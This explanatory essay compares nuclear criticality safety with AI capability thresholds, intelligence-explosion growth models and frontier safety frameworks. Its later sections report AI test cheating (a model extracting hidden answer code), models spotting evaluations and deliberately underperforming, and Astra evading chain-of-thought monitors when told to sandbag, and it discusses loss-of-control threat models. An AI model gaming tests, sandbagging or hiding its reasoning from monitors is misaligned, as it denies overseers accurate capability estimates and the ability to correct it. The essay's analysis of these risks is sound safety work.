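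The NCSD Education Committee attributes the fall in accidents to the American Nuclear Society's standards, stricter hazard analysis, sturdier design, shared lessons, closer oversight and more formal procedures, but does not try to separate their effects. Accidents also became more expensive. Early plants often restarted after little more than a clean-up, but since the mid-1970s an accident has meant a long shutdown or permanent closure.

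Near misses can now close a plant too. The Erwin factory shut for seven months after its spill, according to the Center for Effective Government's *NRC to Release Documents on Spill*. But the regulator was keeping documents about the plant secret, and the public did not hear of the spill for more than a year, according to World Nuclear News' *Military event revealed after over a year*. Other companies could hardly learn from it in the meantime.

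### Two unlikely changes

Modern practice is based on the double contingency principle. Columbia's licence required a process to be designed so that an accident would take "at least two unlikely, independent, and concurrent changes in process conditions". Under this principle, the system should stay subcritical after any single mistake.

As licensed, the precipitation tank at Tokaimura held about 100 litres, and a batch was 2.4 kg of uranium. The smallest critical mass of that uranium was about 5.5 kg.

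| | No more than two batches | Three or more batches |
|---|---|---|
| Weak solution (45 g per litre) | At most 4.5 kg, which fills the tank | Will not fit |
| Strong solution (370 g per litre) | At most 4.8 kg | 7.2 kg or more, so criticality is possible |

If workers lost count while using weak solution, the tank would overflow before it held 5.5 kg. If they used strong solution by mistake but counted correctly, they would put in 2.4 kg, and even a double batch would be safe. The tank could go critical only if workers used strong solution and added at least three batches.

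These mistakes are separate on paper, but in 1999 they were not independent, because the crew made both by deciding to mix a 40-litre lot of strong solution in the tank.

The chance of losing two controls at once depends heavily on whether they fail independently. Suppose each has a one in a thousand chance of being out of action at any moment. If they fail independently, the chance that both are out is one in a million. If there is also a one in ten thousand chance of a shared fault that disables both, the chance of losing both rises to about one in ten thousand, a hundred times higher.

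Columbia's two layers of protection both rested on an analysis that predicted little uranium, in a form that dissolved. The first layer was meant to keep uranium out of the ducts with gaps, overflows and a vertical rise of more than 70 cm. The second was meant to prevent any uranium that did enter from building up, and it relied largely on water. Sprays would wash the deposits away, and monthly samples of the liquid would show how much uranium it contained. But uranium entered steadily in ordinary operation, and most of it was insoluble, so the sprays did not remove it and the samples did not show it. The analysis also required the spray nozzles to point at the inlet, and some did not. The remaining safeguard was a yearly visual inspection, and the people who did it did not think they were looking at uranium.

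Whether two failures are concurrent also depends on inspection, because an early failure that nobody finds can still be present when a later one occurs. A control that fails on average once in ten years, and that someone repairs within a week, is out of action about 0.2% of the time. Two independent controls like that are out together about four times in a million. If nobody checks the same two controls for five years, both are out for about 6% of that time on average.

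### How people read a near miss

At Columbia, staff found uranium in the scrubber for ten years and nothing bad happened. Experiments suggest that people find it hard to treat that kind of history as a warning.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had ended in a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as well as the successful one, and both quite differently from the one who failed, even though luck had made the difference between the near miss and the failure.

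In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley showed two groups the same data on failures and gave one group an extra paragraph about near misses. People with near-miss information chose the riskier option more often. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

Feeling safer can be reasonable, so the researchers also considered whether participants were just updating their beliefs by Bayes' theorem. Suppose, as an invented example, that an engineer expects a certain upset about once in 100 years and, having no idea how dangerous it is, gives it an even chance of causing an accident. The risk is one accident in 200 years. In the first year the upset happens and does no harm. Using the methods applied earlier to clean records, the engineer raises the expected frequency of upsets to 2 in 101 years and lowers the chance that one causes an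 accident from a half to a third. The risk has risen to about one accident in 150 years.

An engineer who noticed only the harmless ending would lower the estimated risk to one in 300 years, while the other engineer would raise the estimate after the same event. The first engineer overlooks that the upset was supposed to be rare, so its occurrence suggests that upsets happen more often than assumed. If upsets were already known to be common, another harmless one would be fair evidence that they are less dangerous than feared.

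The Columbia analysis had assumed that large deposits would not occur, so finding one was mainly evidence against the analysis and only weak evidence that deposits are harmless.

Near misses can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they see them. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, define near misses as "chance-dependent good outcomes" and studied decisions about hazards such as hurricanes and an oil rig in a storm. People took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't occur, and were more inclined to protect themselves when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. Mass limits may encourage the more cautious view, since "three times the limit" is harder to read as a success than "nothing happened".

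These participants were judging described situations, not running a plant, so the experiments can't show how much of the delay at Columbia came from this habit. The evidence from real missions is about reporting. *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (BYU News, 2014) summarizes a study of two decades of unmanned NASA flights, in which staff were less likely to report near misses when the agency emphasized safety less. A low count of near misses can therefore mean that a plant is safe or that its staff have stopped reporting them, and the regulators who passed over JCO had no way to tell which.

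### What nobody had decided to measure

Inspections miss hazards that inspectors don't look for. In 1996, staff at Novosibirsk cleaned a uranium deposit out of one vessel but did not open the next two, which went critical the following year. At Columbia, staff cleaned the inlet but left the packing behind it because the side they could see was clean. At Erwin, inspecting the glovebox would have revealed the yellow liquid but not the pit.

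Uranium accounting can reveal a hidden deposit, but it can't detect changes that leave the uranium where it is, such as water leaking into a package. In August 2024 a company found water in two packages, designed for highly enriched uranium, that it had received from Erwin. It had come from an overhead leak in the storage area and entered through the openings for the tamper seals, according to a report to the regulator that the WISE Uranium Project reproduces.

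## Growth models: whether AI development has a threshold like critical mass

Inspectors who find a deposit of uranium can look up the mass that would make it critical. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that AI developers have no equivalent figure. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they predict that AI systems far more capable than people would kill everyone if anyone built them with methods like today's. They also expect AI to cross abrupt thresholds before then, at points nobody can predict.

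### The chain-reaction comparison

In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that k rises smoothly from just below 1 to just above it as someone adds uranium. Each fission works as it did before, yet the chain reaction now grows instead of dying out. A smooth rise in some measure of AI ability therefore does not guarantee smooth consequences.

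Yudkowsky and Soares draw their evidence that intelligence has thresholds from biology. A human brain has much the same parts as a chimpanzee's and is three or four times as large. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, but only humans went to the Moon. They think some missing piece, such as better long-term memory or the ability to build better AI systems, could have a similar effect on AI. In *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, they add that a laboratory might automate AI research and lose control of it before any event had alarmed the public.

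The chimpanzee comparison shows that small changes in a brain can together greatly change what a species does. But it is a single case, and humans also had language and knowledge that built up over generations. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that AI systems have had some of both from the start, so the human threshold may have no equivalent in AI.

Yudkowsky had earlier used the chain-reaction comparison in a 2008 blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson. He described the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 from layers of graphite and uranium. The 57th layer was much like the 56th, but it raised k to about 1.0006, and the power began to double about every two minutes. Fermi's team had counted neutrons as the pile grew and knew roughly which layer would make it critical, so the reactor is also an example of people approaching a threshold safely. In a 2013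 paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky asked in economic terms how much further improvement an AI gets from each improvement it puts back into its own design.

### Acceleration and loss of control

That question is about an acceleration threshold, beyond which AI research done by AI keeps speeding itself up, but the book's main warning is about a safeguard threshold, the level of ability at which people's methods for monitoring and correcting AI systems stop working.

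AI could cross either threshold without crossing the other. Yudkowsky and Soares write that their conclusion requires only that AI systems keep improving until they surpass people at predicting and steering events, however long that takes and with or without a sudden acceleration.

The two may still be linked. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that people who do less of the research could lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find faults in it. Chan's co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also warns that AI systems able to build their successors might increase the risk of people losing control.

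Nobody has an equation for the safeguard threshold. For the acceleration threshold, economists have adapted a standard model of how research produces new technology.

### The arithmetic of the loop

In the version that Chan and colleagues use, software improves at the rate

dA/dt = E^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the quality of AI software and E is the research effort. The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at once, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. The feedback parameter is r = λ/β.

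When research effort grows steadily, software doubles r times for each doubling of effort. If AI systems running on a fixed stock of chips do all the research, better software also means more or better researchers, so a doubling of software doubles the effort. That produces r more doublings of software, which produce r² more, and so on. In this chain, r plays the same role as k in a chain of fissions.

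When effort rises in proportion to A, the equation becomes dA/dt = c·A^(1+λ−β), where c is a constant. Each doubling of software takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last, which equals 2^(β(1−r)). In the simplest case, β = 1, the factor is 2^(1−r), so each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last at r = 1.2 and 1.15 times as long at r = 0.8.

The table shows how far software improves in the simplest case. The unit of time is the length of the first doubling, and software starts at 1.

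| Time | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.41 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 8 | 11.7 |
| 5 | 16 | 32 | 183 |
| 7 | 35 | 128 | about 137,000 |

After two units of time, the highest and lowest figures differ by about a fifth, but measurements of AI progress are much less precise than that. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) collect published estimates of the factor by which the computing needed to train an equally capable system falls each year. These range from about 1.5, for small training runs, to 10. By the time the curves for r = 0.8 and r = 1.2 differ as much as these estimates do, the r = 1.2 curve is already rising steeply.

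At r = 1.2, the formula reaches infinity after 7.7 units. Chan and colleagues treat such a result as the point where the model breaks down, because hardware speed is limited and some problems must be solved one after another.

Even an ideal observer would need a while to recognise the acceleration. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, imagine someone who sees every improvement as it arrives and knows the starting rate. To tell quickening arrivals from steady ones, this person needs about

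n = (12z²)^(1/3) · ℓ^(−2/3)

improvements, where ℓ is the rise in the logarithm of the arrival rate with each improvement, and z is 1.645 for a 5% chance of error either way. Li and colleagues use figures from Chan's paper for illustration: r is about 1.39, and software at first doubles about every 4.5 months. If each improvement makes software 1% better, the observer needs about 130 of them, and if each makes it 10% better, about 30. By then about 7 or 11 months have passed, out of the 17 that the formula allows before infinity. Real observers see only some of the improvements, late, and do not know the starting rate.

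Unlike a reactor, whose power stays level at k = 1, software keeps doubling at a steady pace at r = 1. Below r = 1 it still improves, but each doubling takes longer than the last. With r = 0.8, software becomes 16 times better in five units of time, compared with 32 times at r = 1. Such a system could still reach the safeguard threshold, but it would take longer.

### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast research effort grew. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which summarizes a 2025 study by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, concludes that AI software has probably been improving fast enough for the loop to accelerate after full automation. Chan and colleagues report a later analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates for three fields of AI research are between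 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% ranges are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values well below 1.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, adjust the evidence to account for limited chips and for AI researchers becoming smarter as well as more numerous. They estimate that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and put the chance of acceleration at about 60%. That figure follows almost entirely from the range, because they treat equal ratios as equally likely, and about 58% of the range lies above 1 on that scale. The 60% therefore mainly reflects how little is known about r.

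Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed near Ho and Whitfill's average, software progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months. Davidson and Houlden also allow for an initial jump in speed when AI takes over the research, and for a limit beyond which software cannot improve. They find a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress at the recent pace would happen in one year, and a 20% chance for more than ten years. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the specific numbers.

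Some of the errors in r have a known direction. Software and computing power grew together over the years the estimates cover, so some of the progress attributed to better software may have come from the extra chips. If so, r would be lower in a loop with a fixed stock of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, which would raise r. Other errors could raise or lower r. For example, Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of published authors, and the result depends on how widely they drew the boundaries of a field.

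### The loop as it is now

These values of r apply to a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the feedback is while people still do much of the research. Their loop strength, L, is the product of the return to research effort, the extra effort that comes from more capable AI, and the extra capability that comes from better software. The return to research effort is close to r, but it counts both chips and researchers as effort. They set it at about 1, because software efficiency and research effort had both been tripling each year.

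The Epoch Capabilities Index measures AI capability by combining scores from many tests. Multiplying software efficiency by 2.7 raises the index by about 6.5 points. More capable AI can in turn speed up AI research. For this loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must multiply research effort by about 2.7, or raise it by roughly 15% per point.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points, and the company's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded, which makes L a little under 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated their gain, and that research as a whole speeds up less than engineering does.

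The 9% is also an average over more than a year. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the recent figure would be 19% a point, above the threshold. The data cannot rule this out, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising.

Their paper also supports a second estimate. If companies spend their research budgets efficiently, the gain per point equals the share of the budget spent on running AI researchers, multiplied by a factor for how far a better model can replace a larger number of copies. An older estimate puts this factor between 0.15 and 0.3. Even at 0.3, the loop would sustain itself only if that share exceeded half of all research spending, and at 0.15 the whole budget would not quite be enough. Nobody outside the companies knows the share. In July 2026, OpenAI said that the part of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold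 in six months, but it did not give the starting level.

Below the threshold, feedback still speeds up progress. Suppose more staff and chips alone would improve software at a certain rate. Those improvements make AI a better researcher, which adds L times as much progress, and that progress in turn adds L² times the original amount. Subcritical multiplication follows the same sum, so with a constant L, progress eventually settles at 1/(1 − L) times the original rate. This is about 2.3 times at L = 0.56 and ten times at L = 0.9. A visible speed-up in AI progress is therefore expected on the way to the threshold and does not show that anyone has crossed it.

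Cunningham and a co-author, Parker Whitfill, work at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. In a note on the paper (METR, 2026), they call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

### What the simple model leaves out

The speed of an excursion depends on how long a neutron takes to cause the next fission. AI research has a similar delay, because someone has to find an improvement, build it into a new system and put that system to work. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time unless this delay shrinks quickly towards zero. Li and colleagues also find, in their own model, that a fixed delay prevents infinite growth in a finite time. Growth can still be faster than exponential with a fixed delay. The largest training runs can take three months or more, according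 to Chan and colleagues, although companies can improve a model without retraining it from scratch.

Chips may be a tighter limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that better algorithms have mostly helped large training runs. They illustrate the extreme case with the formula capability = min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. If T stops growing, capability cannot rise above T², however good the algorithms become. Real algorithms probably depend less on scale than this, but an r measured while T was growing fast could not show how much they depend on it.

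Uneven automation could also end an acceleration early. Suppose training a model involves two equally expensive steps, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step became free, the total cost would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this kind, in which AI quickly exhausts the gains it is good at finding. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2026 paper, similarly models research capacity as growing no faster than the slower of two processes, the growth of effective computing power and the decline in the share of tasks that only people can do.

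Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, uses a reproduction number that has its threshold at 1, like k:

R = χa/σ

Here a is how much a more capable AI raises research productivity, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing and reaches the next system, and σ is how fast further progress gets harder. In this model, more money or chips speed up progress without changing R. R need not cross 1 at any particular level of ability. As research gets harder, σ rises, R falls back below 1, and the acceleration ends.

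Burtsev's example calculations show that an acceleration can stop itself and still change a great deal. In a mild case, R barely exceeds 1 and soon drops back, but broadly human-level AI still arrives after 13 years instead of the 24 it would take without feedback. In the strongest case, the time from that AI to a far more capable one shrinks from 72 years to less than six months. Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback to illustrate different outcomes, so the dates are not forecasts.

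### The case against a threshold

Hanson replied in the 2008 debate that feedback is nothing new. People have always used tools to make better tools, and the economy has still grown fairly steadily for a long time. He argued that the great accelerations of the past, with farming and then industry, came from many innovations that spread between groups, and that no single group kept the gains. He expected AI to improve the same way, through many small advances that competitors would copy.

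Evidence from other industries supports him. Cunningham and colleagues note that in fields from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. Fully automating AI research would be a new situation, though, because better AI software would also increase the supply of AI researchers, which better seeds don't do for plant breeders.

Hanson argues that copying makes it less likely that one laboratory will suddenly leave the rest behind, but in Burtsev's model copying also creates a new risk. Suppose an improvement in one laboratory leads to further improvements 0.7 times as large there and 0.4 times as large in a competitor, and the same holds in reverse. Each laboratory alone has a reproduction number of 0.7, below the threshold of 1, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. Similarly, Mayak's rules required some storage vessels to be kept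 empty because neutrons leaking from one vessel raised k in the next.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society about as gradually as electricity did. They argue that inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use them well are separate steps, and that the later ones take years because organisations change slowly and dangerous work needs proof of safety. They also doubt that intelligence is a single scale on which machines can pass people. They focus instead on power, the ability to affect the world, which they think people can limit with ordinary engineering such as restricted permissions, monitoring and fail-safes.

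The evidence so far fits Cunningham and colleagues' account of adoption. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over three years. But the acceleration threshold concerns what happens inside a few companies, which can use a new model in their own research almost immediately, without waiting for customers or regulators.

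Their engineering argument is stronger against the safeguard threshold. Restricted permissions are a little like a vessel of favourable geometry, since neither requires anyone to know how close the threshold is. But a vessel keeps its shape whatever it holds, whereas a capable AI system might find a way around its restrictions.

Other sceptics accept the loop but expect it to fade quickly. Davidson and Houlden report that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that an acceleration would last beyond a tenfold gain in algorithms. Davidson and Houlden expect at least several further factors of ten. Part of this disagreement is about how far software could improve in principle. Davidson and Houlden estimate between six and sixteen factors of ten, and admit that this involves a fair amount of guesswork.

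Forecasters were mostly sceptical of a near-term acceleration. In August 2025, METR asked for the probability that effective computing power would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among people with a strong forecasting record.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Some differences between a tank of uranium and an AI company make a sudden catastrophe less likely with AI, and others make one harder to avoid.

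| | Fissile material | AI development | Effect on the AI case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the threshold | Experimenters have measured critical masses for many shapes and mixtures | Estimates of r run from 0.4 to 3.6 | Worse |
| What has to be measured | One number, k | Many abilities that improve unevenly | Better in one way, worse in another |
| Crossing the threshold | The reaction stops dying out and grows | Steady improvement becomes quicker | Better |
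| Time for one cycle | Far less than a second for prompt neutrons | Weeks to months | Better |
| What ends the growth | Heat and bubbles, usually within moments | Harder research or too few chips, at an unknown point | Worse |
| State afterwards | Power falls | The new ability remains | Worse |
| Intention | Process plants try to stay below critical | Leading companies want to automate research | Worse |
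| Reach of the harm | In plants, deaths only within about a metre | No agreed limit | Worse, if control is lost |

The most reassuring difference is that AI would cross the threshold more slowly. At Los Alamos in 1958, a stirrer took a tank from subcritical to prompt critical in about a second. By Chan's figures, AI progress would take more than a year to become ten times faster, even after full automation. A value of r slightly above 1 is therefore more like a tank a few cents above critical, where the power doubles slowly enough for someone to act. But someone would have to notice first, and the calculation by Li and colleagues suggests that much of the time could pass before anyone did.

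The analogy is also weaker because a tank is either critical or not, while AI abilities can develop unevenly. An AI could become far better than people at writing software and remain poor at laboratory biology. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration of this kind is more likely in the near term than a general one. No single measurement can cover every ability, so a company that watches one closely may miss a dangerous change in another, much as the staff at Novosibirsk controlled the etching process but missed the bulging of the vessel walls.

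Criticality excursions mostly left things as they were. After a burst the power fell, and the danger came from the radiation already released. In Burtsev's model, however, the more capable systems still exist after an acceleration ends. If they have passed the safeguard threshold, R falls back below 1 too late to help.

The nuclear plants were also trying to avoid criticality, whereas AI companies that aim to automate their own research are trying to strengthen the feedback loop. In that respect they are more like the crews who ran critical experiments. Those crews approached the threshold in steps and used a 1/M plot to estimate how far away it was. After 1946, Los Alamos ran the work by remote control from a quarter of a mile away. AI developers have no equivalent of that distance if a system can act over the internet.

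The most important difference between criticality accidents and AI failures may be how people can learn from them. The sixty recorded criticality accidents killed 21 people, and each affected a small area, so investigators could study them and other plants could change their vessels and rules. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI failures to be mostly limited and correctable too. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that the failure that matters most will leave nobody to correct it. If they are right, trial and error cannot locate the safeguard threshold, and people can learn about it safely only from failures well below it.

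People could learn where the acceleration threshold lies without having an accident. Cunningham and colleagues propose estimating the strength of the loop for each generation of AI and extrapolating to see when it might reach 1. Critical-experiment crews do something similar with neutron counts, though AI generations differ from one another in ways that portions of uranium do not. The data would have to come from inside the AI companies. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standardised reports that include how companies divide their research spending between human staff, experiments and AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figure for the share spent on those AI systems.

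## Capability tests and deployment: what they show about an AI threshold

AI companies don't publish how they divide their research budgets, so outsiders have to use other evidence to judge how close AI is to a threshold. One source is the tests developers run for dangerous abilities before releasing a model, which are the closest thing AI has to a neutron count. Another is how the models behave in use. The public has used chatbots widely since late 2022 without a catastrophe.

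### Lines that people choose

A capability threshold in a developer's safety framework comes with a commitment, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal commitment as an if-then rule. If a measure of risk, such as a test score, reaches a set level, then a measure of protection, such as how well the safeguards block attacks, must also reach a set level. If the company can't provide that protection, it should pause.

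A developer usually argues that a model is below a threshold by showing that it can't do the dangerous task. This argument needs only test results, much as a plant that stays under its mass limit doesn't have to prove anything about its shielding. If the model can do the task, the developer has to argue that safeguards would prevent harm or that the model is unlikely to attempt it.

Engineers derive a mass limit from a measured quantity. JCO's 2.4 kg limit rested on a critical mass of about 5.5 kg, and AI developers have no equivalent figure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) suggests starting from the amount of risk that society will accept. In the British nuclear industry, for example, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. An AI company could choose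 similar figures, work out which abilities would push the risk past them, and set its capability thresholds there. The paper found that companies had not done this, and that it was unclear whether their existing thresholds kept risk acceptable. It also judged estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the only basis for a decision.

Two years later, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) still found that companies set their thresholds ad hoc and with little justification. Its comparison of cyberattack thresholds shows how much the companies differ.

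| Company | Cyber threshold, in brief |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | The model helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| OpenAI, High | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
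| Anthropic | None; the company dropped the category in February 2026 but still runs cyber tests |

DeepMind's threshold depends on harm and OpenAI's on ability, so the same model could be over one and under the other. Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm as the number of attempts, times the chance of success, times the damage from each success. In an invented example, criminals try an attack 1,000 times a year, succeed 1% of the time and do a million dollars of damage with each success, so the expected harm is 10 million dollars a year. A model that raises the success rate to 3% adds 20 million. If the developer limits access to vetted users and that cuts the added harm to a tenth, the model adds 2 million. The model's ability is the same in both cases, so a threshold based on ability can't correspond to a fixed amount of expected harm.

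Developers also revise their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Revising a threshold can be right, as it was when engineers at Columbia tightened the scrubber's limit even though the smallest critical mass had not changed.

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and most scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody had yet listed. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may do more in practice. But the weakness on unlisted risks resembles one in the nuclear plants, where slow accidents often came from quantities that nobody had decided to measure.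 Stelling and colleagues also recommend a safety margin below each threshold, because dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly.

### A model judged to be below the line

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the accompanying safety document, places the model above one threshold and below two others. The company treats it as having CB-1 capabilities, which concern known chemical and biological weapons, and so gives it extra biological safeguards. It does not treat it as having CB-2 capabilities, which concern new weapons. On AI research, the card concludes that the model is far from able to replace Anthropic's scientists and engineers, and that internal measures show no sustained doubling of the pace of development attributable to AI.

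Anthropic judged Opus 5.5 to be below CB-2 largely because it differed only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and had not improved on several weaknesses that had counted against that model. In June, Anthropic had found that a still earlier model, Mythos 5, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it ran without safeguards, but had also judged that model to be below CB-2.

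Comparing each model with the last is reasonable if someone also keeps track of the total change. An evaluator who dismisses a 5% gain at each release will miss a near doubling after 14 releases. The operators at Mayak made this mistake in 1957 with small losses of uranium. Anthropic's check for specific weaknesses is stronger evidence than the comparison, because what counts as a weakness that would stop someone making a new weapon stays the same from one release to the next.

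The evidence on AI research has been thinner. In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could easily do the work of its entry-level researchers. By then models had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomous work, scoring too high to be told apart. The decision therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In July, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Opus 5* that the tests were still saturated and that he saw no sign of the company fixing them.

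An internal measure of research speed is better than a survey, if the company measures it well. Outside testing has been brief. METR tested Opus 5.5 for ten business days on five tasks, including a low-budget version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. It wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. Anthropic reports that external testing agreed with its conclusion. METR calls its evaluation preliminary and writes that it was not meant to check compliance with any particular threshold. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

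### A model that crossed the line

OpenAI's experience with its model Astra shows how quickly a judgment of this kind can change. The company first treated a model as High in cyber ability in February 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out the Critical level for Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before from tests run over the previous few days. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that the model had reached that level, and on 3 September the company released it.

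The evidence came from benchmarks and from tests by human experts. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of the answers during training, OpenAI built a second benchmark from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two previously unknown flaws. Human experts then tested Astra against a well-defended browser and operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

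Astra got a perfect score on the benchmark, so the benchmark could no longer measure how capable it was, and OpenAI needed the experts to find out. Similarly, measuring the critical mass of a new mixture in a plant requires bringing real material close to critical.

Anterola and colleagues' model of cyberattacks may explain in part why such an ability can arrive quickly. An attack with many steps succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. They cite a test that simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps. If every step were equally hard and the AI model couldn't retry, the chance of completing all 32 would be as follows.

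| Success rate at each step | Chance of completing 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 73% |

Raising the success rate at each step from 80% to 90% would barely change how often the whole attack succeeds, while raising it from 90% to 99% would make a rare success a usual one. A developer who recorded how far each attempt got would see steady progress during the long period when a count of completed attacks showed almost nothing, much as a neutron counter detects changes that don't appear in an accident record. But the curve has no point like k = 1, so a developer would have to choose the success rate at which to set a threshold.

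Crossing OpenAI's threshold obliged the company to strengthen its safeguards but did not cause a disaster. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and monitored the model during training and testing. In tests of attempts to get around the cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company also restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first. This resembles the rule that sends a crew behind shielding before an assembly gets close to critical. The protection depends on how well the safeguards work, however, and Astra did not refuse about one in twelve of the test requests.

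### Where the tests stop working

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Only five of the 228 tasks in its current suite take 16 hours or longer. In spring 2026 METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable.

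Five tasks give little information about where a model's limit is. A model that solved all five could still have a true success rate as low as 55% on tasks of that length, at 95% confidence. A model that solved three could have a true rate between about 15% and 95%. The suite could not reliably distinguish a later model that could do a month's work from one that could do two days' work. The counters at Vinca misled the crew in a similar way once the radiation exceeded the range they could measure. METR does at least publish the point at which its measurements stop being reliable. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

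Longer tasks would raise the ceiling on what the tests can measure, but they wouldn't solve the problem of cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task forbids. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon therefore depended heavily on how it detected cheating and scored the affected tasks. Counting a cheated task as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, but the model might have been able to complete a task honestly even if its cheating is counted as a failure. METR also notes that a model's instructions can affect how often it cheats.

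Some models may also be able to tell a test from real use. Unlike uranium, which emits the same neutrons whether or not they are measured, a model that detects a test could behave better during it, or deliberately perform worse to seem less capable. Anthropic's August report lists among its limitations that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. Anthropic also acknowledges in the report that models may have stronger hidden abilities than it thinks, and that abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

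OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers instructed Astra to underperform without being caught, the company's monitors failed to notice. These monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote there, and less likely to include incriminating information. The result shows that Astra can hide an ability when instructed to, but not that it did so in the tests behind the Critical decision. Since those tests placed it above the threshold, deliberate underperformance is a bigger worry for models that developers place below it.

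### The argument from years of use

The stronger published arguments that AI is safe combine its record of use with a reason to expect the future to resemble that record. Few writers rely only on the fact that nothing terrible has happened.

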